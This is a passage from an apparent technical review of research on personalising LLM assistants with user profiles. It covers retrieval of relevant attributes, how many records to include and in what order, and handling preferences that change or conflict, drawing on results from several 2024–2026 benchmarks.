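
The models' choices are partly defensible, because the instructions counted any effect on the response as relevance. Read literally, that covers almost any fact about a person, since almost any fact could affect the choice of examples. The annotators apparently applied a stricter test, closer to whether the attribute *should* affect the response. They were also judging for strangers, and the requests did not come from the users whose attributes they saw. Users might disagree with the annotators about which personal touches are welcome.

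The gains from training are also less certain than they look in the table. The stated test set contains only five of the 41 requests, so the difference between the two trained models could easily be chance. Like the attribute verifier, both models learned from the same annotators whose votes decided the scores. Before the experiment, Llama 3.3 removed user-request pairs with fewer than two potentially relevant attributes. In ordinary use, more requests would have no relevant attributes, so a model that selects too many attributes would have even lower precision.

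### One relevant entry among a thousand

Finding a relevant entry is much easier for a language model than leaving out the irrelevant ones. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses WildChat, with 2,500 long conversations and extracted attributes that people verified. In its retrieval test, a model must pick out the one entry relevant to a question from among 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen distractors.

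With 100 distractors, all seven models found the right entry in 90–97% of cases. With 1,000, DeepSeek-V3.2 still found it in 95% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 94%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 fell to about 90%, Qwen3-Max to 79%, GPT-4.1 mini to 77% and Llama 4 Maverick to 53%. Embedding search dropped to 49% and keyword search to 21% as the number of distractors grew.

The best models' results look far better than those in the relevance experiment because the task is different. GPT-5.2 wrote each question around the entry that the model had to find, and most of the random distractors would have had no plausible connection with the question. There was always exactly one right entry, so the test does not measure over-selection. It shows that a good language model can recognise an obviously relevant entry in a long list, and that the standard search programs often can't, which makes them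 risky as a first filter.

### Facts in unrelated conversations

Okite and colleagues suspected that existing tests make similarity search look better than it is. They calculated how often the relevant conversation is more similar to the request than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, which would be 50% of the time if similarity were no help. The figure was 98.7% for PrefEval, 97.8% for LongMemEval and 91.2% for PersonaMem, three widely used tests of memory and personalisation. A system can therefore do well on them simply by finding conversations on the same subject as the request.

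Their own benchmark, LUCid, removes this advantage. It contains 1,936 queries, each with a history of up to 500 conversations. The right answer depends on something about the user, such as age, country, religion, health, profession or communication style. The user never states this outright, so the model has to infer it from one or more conversations. For each query, the researchers chose the relevant conversations that resembled it least and the irrelevant ones that resembled it most. The relevant conversation was closer to the query than a random distractor in 51.2% of cases overall, but in only 22.1% of cases in a hard subset of 895 queries about age, location, and religion or culture.

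In histories of 200 conversations, embedding search placed a relevant conversation among its top ten for 34% of all queries but only 0.8% of the hard ones. Ten random picks out of 200 would find one relevant conversation 5% of the time, so the search did worse than chance on hard queries. Summarising conversations into a memory bank before searching raised the figure for hard queries to only 8%, because the system still searched the summaries by similarity.

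Many systems have a second model reorder the first search's results, a step known as reranking. In another test, a model had to choose ten conversations from a set of 30 that always included the relevant ones. Random choice would find a single relevant conversation a third of the time, but GPT-5.4 mini found it for only 8% of hard queries and Qwen3.5 27B for 13%. When the researchers told the models to look beyond surface similarity, GPT-5.4 mini rose to only 12%, while Qwen rose to 35%, about the same as chance. The bias towards shared subjects therefore also affects language models with no special training in search.

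Okite and colleagues also removed the search step and gave four models everything the user had said in 50 conversations. An LLM judge then decided whether each answer suited the user.

| Model | Query only | Full history | Relevant conversation only | Fact stated outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.4% | 51.4% | 70.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 46.1% | 49.0% | 74.4% | 95.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.9% | 49.3% | 78.2% | 95.4% |
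| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.7% | 57.2% | 80.4% | 96.4% |

Even without any information about the user, the models gave suitable answers nearly half the time, and adding the full history helped little for three of the four. Providing only the relevant conversation helped far more. The gap of 16–24 points between the last two columns reflects the difficulty of inferring the fact from what the user said. Extracting such facts beforehand could close much of this gap. If the system has already inferred and stored that a user is a teenager, the model only has to recognise that age matters for a workout.

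These are small or mid-sized models, and LUCid is deliberately adversarial. It shows what happens when the relevant facts don't resemble the user's request and the irrelevant ones do, but it doesn't measure how common such cases are.

### How often this matters in real use

In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 27,218 messages between ten people and an AI companion over periods of up to 120 days. In a random sample of 1,169 messages, only 3.4% needed anything from outside the current thread, which suggests that a model usually doesn't need to select anything from the user's past.

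When the past mattered, the oldest message needed was a median of 2,157 messages back. In these distant cases, keyword search placed a needed message in its top five only 24.8% of the time, and taking the five most recent messages worked 2.2% of the time. Taking the five most recent worked 95.9% of the time across all messages, including those that needed only the current thread, so an average over ordinary use would hide the failure almost completely.

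Deciding when to search was just as hard. A detector given each message and the three before it barely distinguished messages that needed information from the past from those that didn't. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.53–0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Detectors reached 0.80 on questions written for the benchmark, but Behnam and colleagues point out that such questions share more words with their evidence than real messages do. This supports the suspicion that existing tests overstate how well similarity search works.

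The 3.4% figure probably understates how often a profile could help, because the labelling procedure begins with what a message refers to, such as "that job I told you about". A request for a workout routine refers to nothing in the past, yet the user's age should still affect the answer. The sample was ten users of a companion app, who may differ from people who want help with shopping or travel, and three of the ten sent no sampled message that needed past context.

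In *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, Hayashi and Shin (2026) report more favourable results for similarity search, with newer and stronger models. They tested the models on 180 multiple-choice questions about invented users from PersonaMem-v2. Each model saw either the user's whole history or a small selection of sentences that embedding search ranked as most similar to the request. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 54.4% of the questions correctly in both cases. GPT-5.6-terra answered 43.3% correctly with the whole history and 40.6% with the selection, a difference that could be due to chance.

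The two methods did equally well partly because neither worked well. The search found at least one sentence of the relevant evidence for only 61% of the questions. When Hayashi and Shin gave the models only the evidence, accuracy rose to 70.0% for Claude and 58.9% for GPT, in each case 15.6 points higher than with the full history. Even strong recent models are therefore much less accurate when the relevant facts are mixed with everything else. PersonaMem is also one of the tests in which the relevant text usually resembles the request, so similarity search should do worse on tests where it doesn't.

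Hayashi and Shin suggest a remedy they did not test, in which a language model first rewrites the request as a list of preferences it might depend on. For a morning routine, it might list working hours, sleep and health, and the system could then search for each. This could help it find a remark about night shifts, which is much closer to "working hours" than to "morning routine".

### Learning from the quality of the answer

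Another approach is to train the search on results. Yuan and colleagues built a system called PURPLE, in which a small network scores each record based on the request and the user's other records. During training, the network draws 32 different selections of records for each request. A separate, fixed language model then calculates how probable the known correct response is with each selection in the prompt. Selections that make it more probable get a higher reward, and the network adjusts its scores to favour them.

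Because this method rewards whole selections of records, it can learn how records interact. In the film example, a record about comedies and another about films for young children might each help a little, but together they could steer the model towards family films that the user does not want on a Friday night. Choosing records by individual similarity ignores this effect.

Yuan and colleagues report that PURPLE consistently outperformed similarity-based selection on nine tasks, including tagging films, predicting ratings and writing headlines. Such tasks have a reference answer, because the user has already given the rating or written the headline. Choosing a restaurant for a client dinner has none, so the system would need another signal, such as whether the user booked the restaurant and liked it, and that signal would be much sparser and noisier.

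### When a trait implies a different kind of preference

All these methods assume that the profile contains the relevant fact, or at least evidence for it. Sometimes it contains only a trait that makes a preference more likely. *VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer such a trait from conversations and then map it to a preference of another kind. The benchmark has 3,504 invented users, each with two to four conversations about work and leisure, for a total of 12,239 conversations.

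In the first task, the user describes a distressing event and the model must offer support. To do so, it must infer which of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) is dominant in the user from the way they talk about topics such as sport or work. It must then work out which ways of coping suit people with that trait and choose the one that best fits the event. In the second task, the model must infer the user's occupation, map it to one of six types of vocational interest, and judge whether the user's hobbies are of the same type. For example, a teacher (a "social" occupation) who composes music (an "artistic" interest) would be a mismatch.

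The table gives averages over six models for each method. The fine-tuned models, which had further training on the benchmark's own examples, were mostly smaller than the others.

| What the model received | Chose the right way of coping | Judged the match correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 21.5% | 50.0% |
| Whole history | 18.4% | 60.8% |
| Summary of the user | 24.2% | 62.2% |
| Records found by keyword search | 21.5% | 55.5% |
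| Records found by similarity of meaning | 22.7% | 55.7% |
| Whole task learned by fine-tuning | 18.0% | 84.0% |

On the coping task, no method improved on the bare request by more than three points. Fine-tuning made the replies read much more like the reference answers but did not help the models choose the right strategy. On the second task, where guessing scores 50%, a summary helped more than search, and fine-tuning helped most.

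To find where fine-tuned models fail, Jiang and colleagues gave them parts of the reasoning. When the profile stated the preferred way of coping outright, accuracy was 100%. When it stated only the personality trait and the model had to infer the preferred way of coping, accuracy fell to 57–68%, even though the model no longer had to weigh several suitable strategies against the event. When the model had to do that too, accuracy fell to 21–22%. Having to infer the trait as well lowered it only slightly, to 18–19%. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is inferring the way of coping from the trait. Judging by their figures, choosing among the suitable strategies appears to be nearly as serious a difficulty, at least on the coping task.

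Training the models to reason explicitly through the trait and the mapping raised accuracy by 44 points on the coping task and by 8 on the other task. This training requires someone to supply the mapping. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini to infer the mapping from the data, its links between traits and ways of coping differed markedly from those built into the benchmark.

This disagreement does not prove GPT-5-mini wrong about people, because the benchmark derives the correct answer for each invented user from psychological research on average tendencies. A real extravert may cope in a way that is unusual for extraverts. A low score on the first task therefore means that a model failed to reproduce a particular set of generalisations, which is a weaker finding than failing to understand a user. This objection applies less to the second task because its occupational types come from a public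 database of the US Department of Labor.

### Using personality to sort preferences

Personality can also be used to filter stated preferences. For *Can LLMs Discern the Traits Influencing Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 1,200 preference statements on 20 topics, and labelled each with a high or low level of one of the Big Five traits. For example, an anxious traveller might prefer a three-hour layover and a relaxed one a tight 45-minute connection. If the same trait also affects choices about money or films, a preference about flights could help to predict those choices.

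One study tested Gemma 3 4B, a small model, on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. None of the preferences in the prompt revealed the answer directly.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No preferences | 25.75% |
| Five preferences reflecting mixed traits | 29.25% |
| Five preferences matching the question's trait | 63.00% |
| The same five plus two that did not match | 61.75% |
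| Five matching preferences, each with its true trait label | 76.00% |
| Preferences found by an ordinary embedding search | 30.25% |
| Preferences found by a search trained to match traits | 43.00% |

The rise from 29% to 63% is large, but the first five rows are weak evidence of what an assistant could achieve, because Zhao and colleagues selected matching preferences using the dataset's own annotations, including the trait behind each question. A real assistant has no such labels. The last two rows are more realistic because the system had to find suitable preferences itself. Ordinary search did barely better than mixed preferences, and training it on traits closed only part of the gap.

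The questions also favour the method, because the researchers kept only those in which the correct option clearly expressed the same trait as the preference and the other options did not. This makes the benchmark a good test of whether a model can use a trait, but it doesn't measure how well personality predicts people's choices. Many everyday choices depend more on price, habit or the other people involved.

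Gemma was also poor at recognising low levels of most traits. It identified high levels of all five traits from preference statements in 95–100% of cases, but low levels of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness in only 0–5%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to training that biases models towards socially desirable descriptions. An assistant with this bias would keep recommending new things to someone who likes routine.

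When a new user has said nothing relevant, knowing a personality trait may still be better than knowing nothing. But the trait is usually inferred from chats, and the inference may go beyond what the chats support. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend treating any preference predicted from a trait as a weak starting assumption, to be overridden by whatever the user says directly. For example, if an anxious traveller asks for tight connections, the assistant should book them.

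## Deciding how many records to supply and in what order

After ranking a user's records by relevance, a system still has to decide how many to include in the prompt. Most systems supply a fixed number, often five, but a request to convert miles to kilometres needs none, and a holiday plan may need several.

### More history can make answers worse

In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of profile length using LaMP, a benchmark in which a model tries to reproduce what a real user did. Its six tasks are identifying which paper an author cited, tagging a film, predicting a review's rating, writing a news headline, titling a research paper and paraphrasing a tweet. The records are the user's past examples, such as film descriptions with the tags the user chose. An embedding search picked the records most similar to the request, and Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small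 model, wrote the answers. The quality index combines the scores on all six tasks.

| Records supplied | Quality index | Tokens added to the prompt | Answers worse than with no records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.15 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 97.56 | 200 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 98.45 | 560 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 98.71 | 918 | 23.2% |
| 10 | 97.93 | 1,755 | 31.7% |

The first record brings more than half of the total improvement, and the first three bring about 90%. Going from five records to ten nearly doubles the added text and lowers quality by 0.8 points. Ten records are still better than none on average, but they make almost a third of the answers worse. Liu and colleagues tested only these numbers of records, so the best number could be anywhere between three and ten.

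Yuan and colleagues also found that performance on the tweet task fell slightly when PURPLE supplied ten or fifteen records instead of five. *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy on film, book and beauty-product data fell as the list of past interactions grew, and that the best length depended on the dataset.

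Performance peaks at a much larger number of records when each record is a short attribute. In *DEEPPERSONA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) generated detailed profiles of invented people and had language models answer requests such as "Plan a two-week vacation that maximizes relaxation but stays under $5k". An LLM judge scored the answers on ten criteria. Most scores rose until the profile had 200–250 attributes, then fell noticeably at 300.

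This is compatible with a peak near five records. A LaMP record takes up nearly 200 tokens, while an attribute may be only a few words, and planning a holiday or career draws on more of a person's life than tagging a film does. The judge also rewarded answers for using more relevant attributes, which favours long profiles. The generator made each profile consistent, so performance would probably peak at a shorter length with a real profile that contains errors and contradictions.

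### Preferences lost in long conversations

Unrelated text can also make a model overlook a preference the user has plainly stated. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces the PrefEval benchmark to measure this. The user states a preference and, after many unrelated exchanges, asks a question to which a generic answer would probably violate it. For example, someone who dislikes jazz asks for things to do in New Orleans.

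The table shows how often models respected the preference on one topic, restaurants for travellers. The reminder was one sentence telling the model to consider the user's stated preferences.

| Model | 10 exchanges | 10, with reminder | 300 exchanges | 300, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
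| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 98% | 11% | 70% |
| o4-mini | 23% | 98% | 2% | 54% |
| o3 | 71% | 100% | 5% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten exchanges (about 3,000 tokens), the reminder fixed nearly all the failures for six of the seven models. These models could find the preference but did not use it unprompted. After 300 exchanges (about 103,000 tokens), the reminder was enough only for o1-preview, so most of the others probably had trouble finding the preference too. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

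Across all 20 topics in PrefEval, Zhao and colleagues found that retrieving the five exchanges most similar to the request worked best for most of the older models they tested. However, PrefEval is one of the tests that favour similarity search.

One of Zhao and colleagues' results seems to contradict the idea that longer profiles do harm. When the user stated more preferences during the conversation, even on unrelated topics, Claude 3 Sonnet became more likely to respect the first one. They suggest that the extra preferences draw the model's attention to preferences in general. But they checked only whether the answer respected the first preference, so they would not have noticed if it also used the irrelevant ones.

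### Adding records until they stop helping

Liu and colleagues designed ENOUGH, a system that chooses how many records to include in the profile for each request. It starts with an empty profile and 20 candidate records from an embedding search. At each step it either adds one record or stops, up to ten records. The goal is the shortest profile that is almost as useful as the best one that could be built from the candidates.

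Like PURPLE, ENOUGH learns from cases with a known answer. For a profile S, ℓ(S) is the average log-probability per token that a fixed language model assigns to that answer when S is in the prompt. The score has three parts.

The gain compares the profile with no profile at all:

g(S) = ℓ(S) − ℓ(∅)

The specificity, p(S), measures how much of the benefit comes from the records being this user's own. Any film description with a tag may help a model by showing what a tag looks like. For each record r in the profile, Liu and colleagues therefore calculate Δᵣ, the amount by which ℓ falls if they remove the record. They then put three other users' records in its place, one at a time, and calculate the same quantity for each (Δᵣ₁, Δᵣ₂ and Δᵣ₃). The replacements match the original in task, subject, length, similarity to the request and, where possible, date. The specificity of one record is

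ρᵣ = max(Δᵣ, 0) − ⅓ [max(Δᵣ₁, 0) + max(Δᵣ₂, 0) + max(Δᵣ₃, 0)]

and p(S) is the average of ρᵣ over the profile. If g(S) is zero or negative, p(S) is zero, so a harmful profile earns no credit for having even worse replacements.

The cost, c(S), is the number of tokens that the profile adds, divided by a fixed budget. The total score is

J(S) = g(S) + 0.4 p(S) − 0.10 c(S)

Liu and colleagues divide g and p by their typical size in each task before adding them, so that no task dominates. They chose the weights 0.4 and 0.10 using separate development data.

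Suppose the request is to tag a film, and record A is a similar film that the user tagged "dystopia". Leaving out the scaling, A raises ℓ by 0.50. The three matched records change it by +0.50, +0.40 and −0.10. The last counts as zero, so their average is 0.30 and the specificity of A is 0.20. If A takes up 0.3 of the budget, then

J(A) = 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.20 − 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.55

Record B is a long description of another dystopian film and adds little that is new. With both records, the gain is 0.52, the specificity is still 0.20 and the cost is 0.9:

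J(A, B) = 0.52 + 0.08 − 0.09 = 0.51

The method stops after A if no longer profile scores higher. But suppose that a third record, C, is informative only in combination with the other two, and that all three together score 0.66. The method should then add B despite the temporary drop. Formally, the value of a profile is the best score that can be reached from it:

V(S) = max { J(S), max over d of V(S + d) }

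where d is any record that could come next. The method should stop when J(S) is at least as high as the value of every possible next step.

An assistant can't calculate any of this without the right answer. Even with the answer, it couldn't feasibly test every profile, because 20 candidate records can form more than 700 billion ordered profiles of up to ten. Liu and colleagues therefore explore a small fraction of these profiles during training and teach a small network, the controller, to predict the eventual gain, specificity and cost of each possible next step. In use, the controller makes all the selections and the language model runs only once.

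### What stopping early achieves

ENOUGH scored higher than eight other methods on all six tasks. The strongest of the eight, PURPLE, always supplied five records from the same pool of 20. ENOUGH scored 3.51 points higher than PURPLE on average and used 43.6% fewer profile tokens (510 instead of 905).

This index sets ENOUGH's own score to 100, so the lead is about 3.5% in relative terms. In absolute terms, accuracy on film tags rose from 52.1% to 53.9%, and a measure of word overlap with the real headlines rose from 19.4 to 19.9. Scores on this index can't be compared with those in the table of fixed lengths, which evidently uses another scale, since five records chosen by similarity get 98.71 there but 92.17 here. The shorter prompts cut the typical response time only slightly, from 398 milliseconds to 370.

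However, three annotators preferred ENOUGH's headlines and tweets in 58.7% of comparisons and called about 23% ties. They did not know which method had produced each text.

ENOUGH still made 15.0% of answers worse than they would have been with no profile, compared with 23.2% for five records chosen by similarity and 13.2% for a single record. A system whose priority is to avoid making answers worse might therefore do better with one record, or with a stricter threshold for adding any.

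To check the stopping decisions, Liu and colleagues tried all 517 possible profiles in each of 300 small cases with six candidates and at most four records. ENOUGH's choice was close enough to the best in 81.8% of cases, compared with 64.1% for always supplying four records. A version that looked only one step ahead reached 68.5%, so planning for combinations such as A, B and C is worthwhile.

In another test, the controller had to continue after it had decided to stop. One more record improved the total score in 18.0% of cases and made the answer worse in 16.9%. Three more records improved the total score in 9.9% of cases and made the answer worse in 35.9%. In the remaining cases, the extra records either did not help or improved the answer too little to raise the total score.

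Part of the saving in tokens comes from the cost weight, which penalises longer profiles. When Liu and colleagues set it to zero, the average profile grew from 512 to 741 tokens and quality rose slightly, from 99.9 to 100.2. A developer who cares little about prompt length could accept the longer profiles, although Liu and colleagues report that they were also riskier.

Adding a near-duplicate or random record to the candidates hardly changed ENOUGH's results, whereas adding one that resembled the request but showed the user behaving differently raised the share of worsened answers from 13.1% to 19.0%.

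The experiments used only models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and, like PURPLE's, only tasks with a known answer. Whether a larger model also does best with so few records remains untested.

### How much of the benefit is personal

The comparison with other users' records also shows that much of a profile's benefit is not specific to the user. The user's own records raised the log-probability of the right answer by 0.041 per token. Matched records from other users raised it by 0.024, nearly 60% as much, and random records from other users raised it by only 0.012.

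*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) explains that the matching is necessary because a random user's history is usually about different subjects, so a drop in performance may reflect the change of subject as well as the change of person. In its experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model given random histories scored 7.9 points below a version trained to work without any history. The model scored 1.3 points below that version with histories from similar users, 1.1 points above it with a history assembled from the most similar items of many other users, and 2.2 points above it with the user's own history.

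In both studies, much of the apparent personalisation comes from having examples on the right subject, which a developer could obtain without storing anything about the user. Personal information adds a smaller benefit, and Liu and colleagues found that quality fell when they removed specificity from the score.

### The order of records

Five records can appear in 120 different orders, and a language model may answer differently for each. PURPLE accounts for this during training by giving each record a score between 0 and 1 and using the Plackett–Luce model to turn the scores into probabilities for ordered lists. Plackett–Luce draws the first record with a probability proportional to its score, removes it, draws the second from those left in the same way, and so on.

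If three records have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability of drawing the first and then the second is 0.6/1.0 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.45. The probability of drawing them in reverse order is 0.3/1.0 × 0.6/0.7, or about 0.26. Each order receives its own reward, so training can favour one arrangement of the same records over another. After training, PURPLE takes the five highest-scoring records and lists them from highest to lowest.

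Yuan and colleagues compared PURPLE's order with five random orders of the same records. PURPLE's order produced the best of the six answers more often than the orders from three rival methods did in the same test. However, the test counted only wins, so the differences in quality may have been tiny.

In *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) placed the most relevant records first, last or in the middle, and concluded that records near the start of the prompt influence the output more. Putting the most relevant records first worked best on four of the six LaMP tasks, but most of the differences were below 2%. The largest was on headlines, where the word-overlap score was 0.161 with the most relevant records first and 0.152 with them last. On the other two tasks, citations and film tags, putting them in the middle worked best.

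These results come from Flan-T5-base, a model with only 250 million parameters that accepted at most 512 tokens. Wu and colleagues note that full records often exceeded this limit and had to be shortened. If text was cut from the end of the list, the best records would have been less likely to be cut when placed first, an advantage unrelated to the model's attention.

A system can sometimes supply more history within the same limit by shortening each record instead of choosing fewer. Wu and colleagues kept only the user's own part of each record, such as the headline without the article, and used the space for more records. On film tags, this raised the F1 score from 0.571 to 0.626. It does not work for product ratings, where a "4" means nothing without the review.

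Newer work suggests that order affects individual answers more than averages. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) randomly shuffled users' histories of video-game purchases and reviews before a language model ranked new items. Average ranking quality hardly changed, but the language model's results varied much more between shuffles than those of two conventional recommenders, SASRec and BERT4Rec. Chronological order was not always best. An assistant could therefore give the same user different recommendations just because it listed their purchases in a different order, and a benchmark average would not reveal this.

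Order also affects selection. When Liu and colleagues made ENOUGH's controller ignore the order of the records it had already chosen, quality fell from 99.9 to 99.2 and the share of worsened answers rose from 15.0% to 17.5%.

### Deleting noisy items from a history

A system can start with the user's full history and remove the records that mislead it, instead of building a profile from nothing. In *Post-Training Denoising of User Profiles with LLMs in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation*, Dervishaj, Maistro and colleagues (2026) used language models to do this for a conventional recommender, which predicts what a user will like from the behaviour of many users.

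For each user, the researchers set aside one item the user had chosen and noted how highly the recommender ranked it. They gave a language model the user's recent history, the item and its rank, and asked which one or two past items to delete to improve that rank. If the deletion did not improve it, they kept the original history. They then tested the recommender on a different item, the user's most recent choice.

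The best result was a 13% relative rise in the hit rate, the share of users whose most recent choice appeared among the top ten recommendations. It came from Mistral NeMo on the Amazon CDs and vinyl dataset, and covers only the 42% of users whose histories were changed because the deletion had already helped with another item. Across all users, the same set-up improved the hit rate by 4.7%, and no combination of model, prompt and dataset improved any measure by more than 4.9%.

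Simpler methods put even this in doubt. On the same dataset, deleting two recent items at random improved the hit rate by 2.5%, though that could be chance. Trying every possible deletion of two recent items and keeping the one that most improved the rank of the set-aside item raised the hit rate by 12.3% across all users. This brute-force search uses the same set-aside item and needs no language model. In 24% of cases, the language model Mistral named an item that was not in the user's history, an error the search can't make.

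The deleted items were not necessarily mistakes. On the film dataset, deletions improved recommendations whether the user had given the deleted film one star or five. A five-star film probably reflects a real preference, but one that was misleading about the user's next choice. It could still be useful for a later request, so it is safer to leave such items out of one prompt than to erase them from the store.

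## Handling entries that are out of date or in conflict

A five-star film rating that misleads a recommender about one choice may still help with the next, but an entry such as "Lives in Bristol" becomes false when the user moves. An assistant can easily spot an outdated entry if the user announces the change. This is harder if the only clue is an event that suggests a change, and it may be impossible if two entries conflict and neither has a date. The client-dinner profile contains "Vegetarian", from a chat in 2023, and a ribeye steak, from last month's receipt, so the right restaurant depends on what other information the assistant has.

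| What the assistant knows | Kind of conflict | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The user has since written "I eat meat again" | Stated change | Any suitable restaurant, including a steakhouse |
| The receipt is newer than the chat | Possible implied change | A steakhouse, but only if the steak was the user's own |
| Both entries, but no dates or origins | Undated conflict | A restaurant that does both meat and vegetarian dishes well |

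In the second case, a receipt for one person instead of two would be much stronger evidence that the user eats meat.

### Changes the user states

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep up when users explicitly change their preferences. In each of 1,200 dialogues, a user states a preference about food, music or learning, replaces it at least once, and then asks for the current one. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, answered correctly 47.1% of the time when the preference had one earlier value and 31.7% when it had six.

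These figures understate the model's ability. In half of the dialogues, shortly before the question, the user mentions "still thinking about" an old value, which could easily be mistaken for a change of mind. When there was one earlier value, Qwen was right in 73% of the dialogues without this remark but only 21% of those with it.

A follow-up test removed the ambiguity by having the user say that the old value was no longer current and having the question tell the model to ignore later mentions of earlier choices. Guo and colleagues then changed only the position of the user's statement. Qwen gave the old value in 14.8% of cases when the statement came 20–32 messages before the question, and in 36.7% when it came 2–8 messages before. GPT-4o never gave the old value, and its few errors came from confusing one preference with another, such as a music genre with a diet. On a more varied set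 of dialogues, moving the statement closer to the question raised Qwen's use of old values by only 6 percentage points and did not raise it for Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-4o.

Newer reasoning models handle stated changes well. In a test with 256 earlier values, GPT-4o returned an outdated value in 32 of 36 cases, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes. Guo and colleagues also tested models on booking and scheduling problems, such as choosing a venue, caterer and shuttle after the client had revised or withdrawn several requirements. Four reasoning models found the best option in 88–95 of 96 attempts. The other attempts failed because the replies were unusable or incomplete, not because the models relied on old requirements.

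A stated change, such as the negation "I'm no longer a vegetarian", can still get lost if the assistant works from a summary of the user. Spotify generates written taste profiles for millions of listeners. *Textual User Taste* (Damianou, 2026) reports that these profiles respond well when a listener asks for more of something but have trouble with negation and short-term changes.

### Why an old value can win

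A model can give an old value even when its internal state still contains the current one. Guo and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state at the moment it answers. In cases where the model gave an old value, the probe assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with only 3–6% for probes trained on shuffled labels. However, a probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use.

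The researchers traced the error to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. When Qwen answered wrongly, the share of its attention that went to the old values rather than the current one was 19.4 percentage points higher than when it answered correctly. In Llama the difference was only 1.2 points, which could be chance, so this explanation is better supported for Qwen.

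To check that attention caused the errors, the researchers paired each failed prompt with a nearly identical one that Qwen answered correctly. The second prompt had the same values in the same places, but the earlier values belonged to other variables and so did not compete with the current one. The researchers then copied the old values' "keys", the numbers that determine how much attention a word attracts, from the successful run into the failed one. This closed 49% of the gap between the two runs, while copying the current value's key made the result worse. The errors therefore seem to occur because the old values attract too much attention, rather than because the current value attracts too little.

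Guo and colleagues use a simplified model to show why the number of old values matters. Suppose that the probability of giving a value equals its share of the attention. If the current value has an attention score of s꜀ and the k old values have scores s₁ to sₖ, then

P(current) = exp(s꜀) / [exp(s꜀) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₖ)]

If the current value attracts twice as much attention as each of k old values, its share of the attention is 2 / (2 + k), or 67% with one old value and 25% with six. With six, the old values together attract more attention than the current value, although each attracts less. The formula illustrates this competition but does not predict error rates, because the tested models always gave their most probable answer, which in this example would still be the current value.

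Shifting attention towards the current value raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 42% to 89% and that of Qwen2.5-3B from 16% to 95%. Adding a sentence with the current value before the question raised them to 65% and 99%. Both remedies relied on a program that had already identified the current value, and a system that can do this could instead leave the old values out of the prompt.

### Changes that events imply

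People often mention what has happened to them without saying how it affects their preferences. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, an early benchmark of changing profiles, with more than 180 simulated histories of up to 60 conversations each. Models had to pick the reply that suited the user's current situation, and GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.0 did so only about half the time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.4% on the successor, PersonaMem-v2, but the questions are different, so the scores can't be compared to measure progress.

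*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model forgetting what the user said and failing to notice a change, which PersonaMem could not do. It includes the outdated preference as one of five possible answers. One invented user enjoys Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and from then on prefers direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. Each of the 360 users has about six months of conversation, averaging 163,000 tokens.

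The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but by an average of only 2.7 points. When they were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29.2% of the time, slightly above the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. So most of the difficulty doesn't come from changes in preferences. Some of it comes from how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They kept only those that five models had all answered wrongly without the history, which removed the questions with an obvious answer. Ten of the 25 models scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

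A smaller experiment is better evidence that models miss implied changes. It used 200 questions about changed preferences and two newer models.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations plus one sentence stating the change | about 49% | about 69% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the models' errors didn't come only from failing to find the evidence. Telling the models about the change helped a lot, though GPT-6 Astra was still wrong about half the time. Searching the history made their answers worse. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% for a random selection of the same size, because a conversation about a new job shares few words with a question about discussion styles.

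People can follow these implications, at least when they are shown the right conversation. Three annotators read the old preference and what the user had said about the event, and the majority picked the intended new preference in 52 of 60 cases. Their task was easier than the models' because they had no long history to read and chose between short descriptions instead of full replies.

However, real events often don't change people's preferences. Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences that a planned new experience might affect, before it and again two weeks later. Only 17.5% of the 470 experiences shifted two or more of the six preferences by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Planned experiences are probably milder than a career change or an illness, but an assistant that revised its profile after every event would still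 often replace a correct entry with a wrong one. Most of the benchmark's questions (59%) concern preferences that did change, so it rewards assistants for revising readily, which could do harm in ordinary use.

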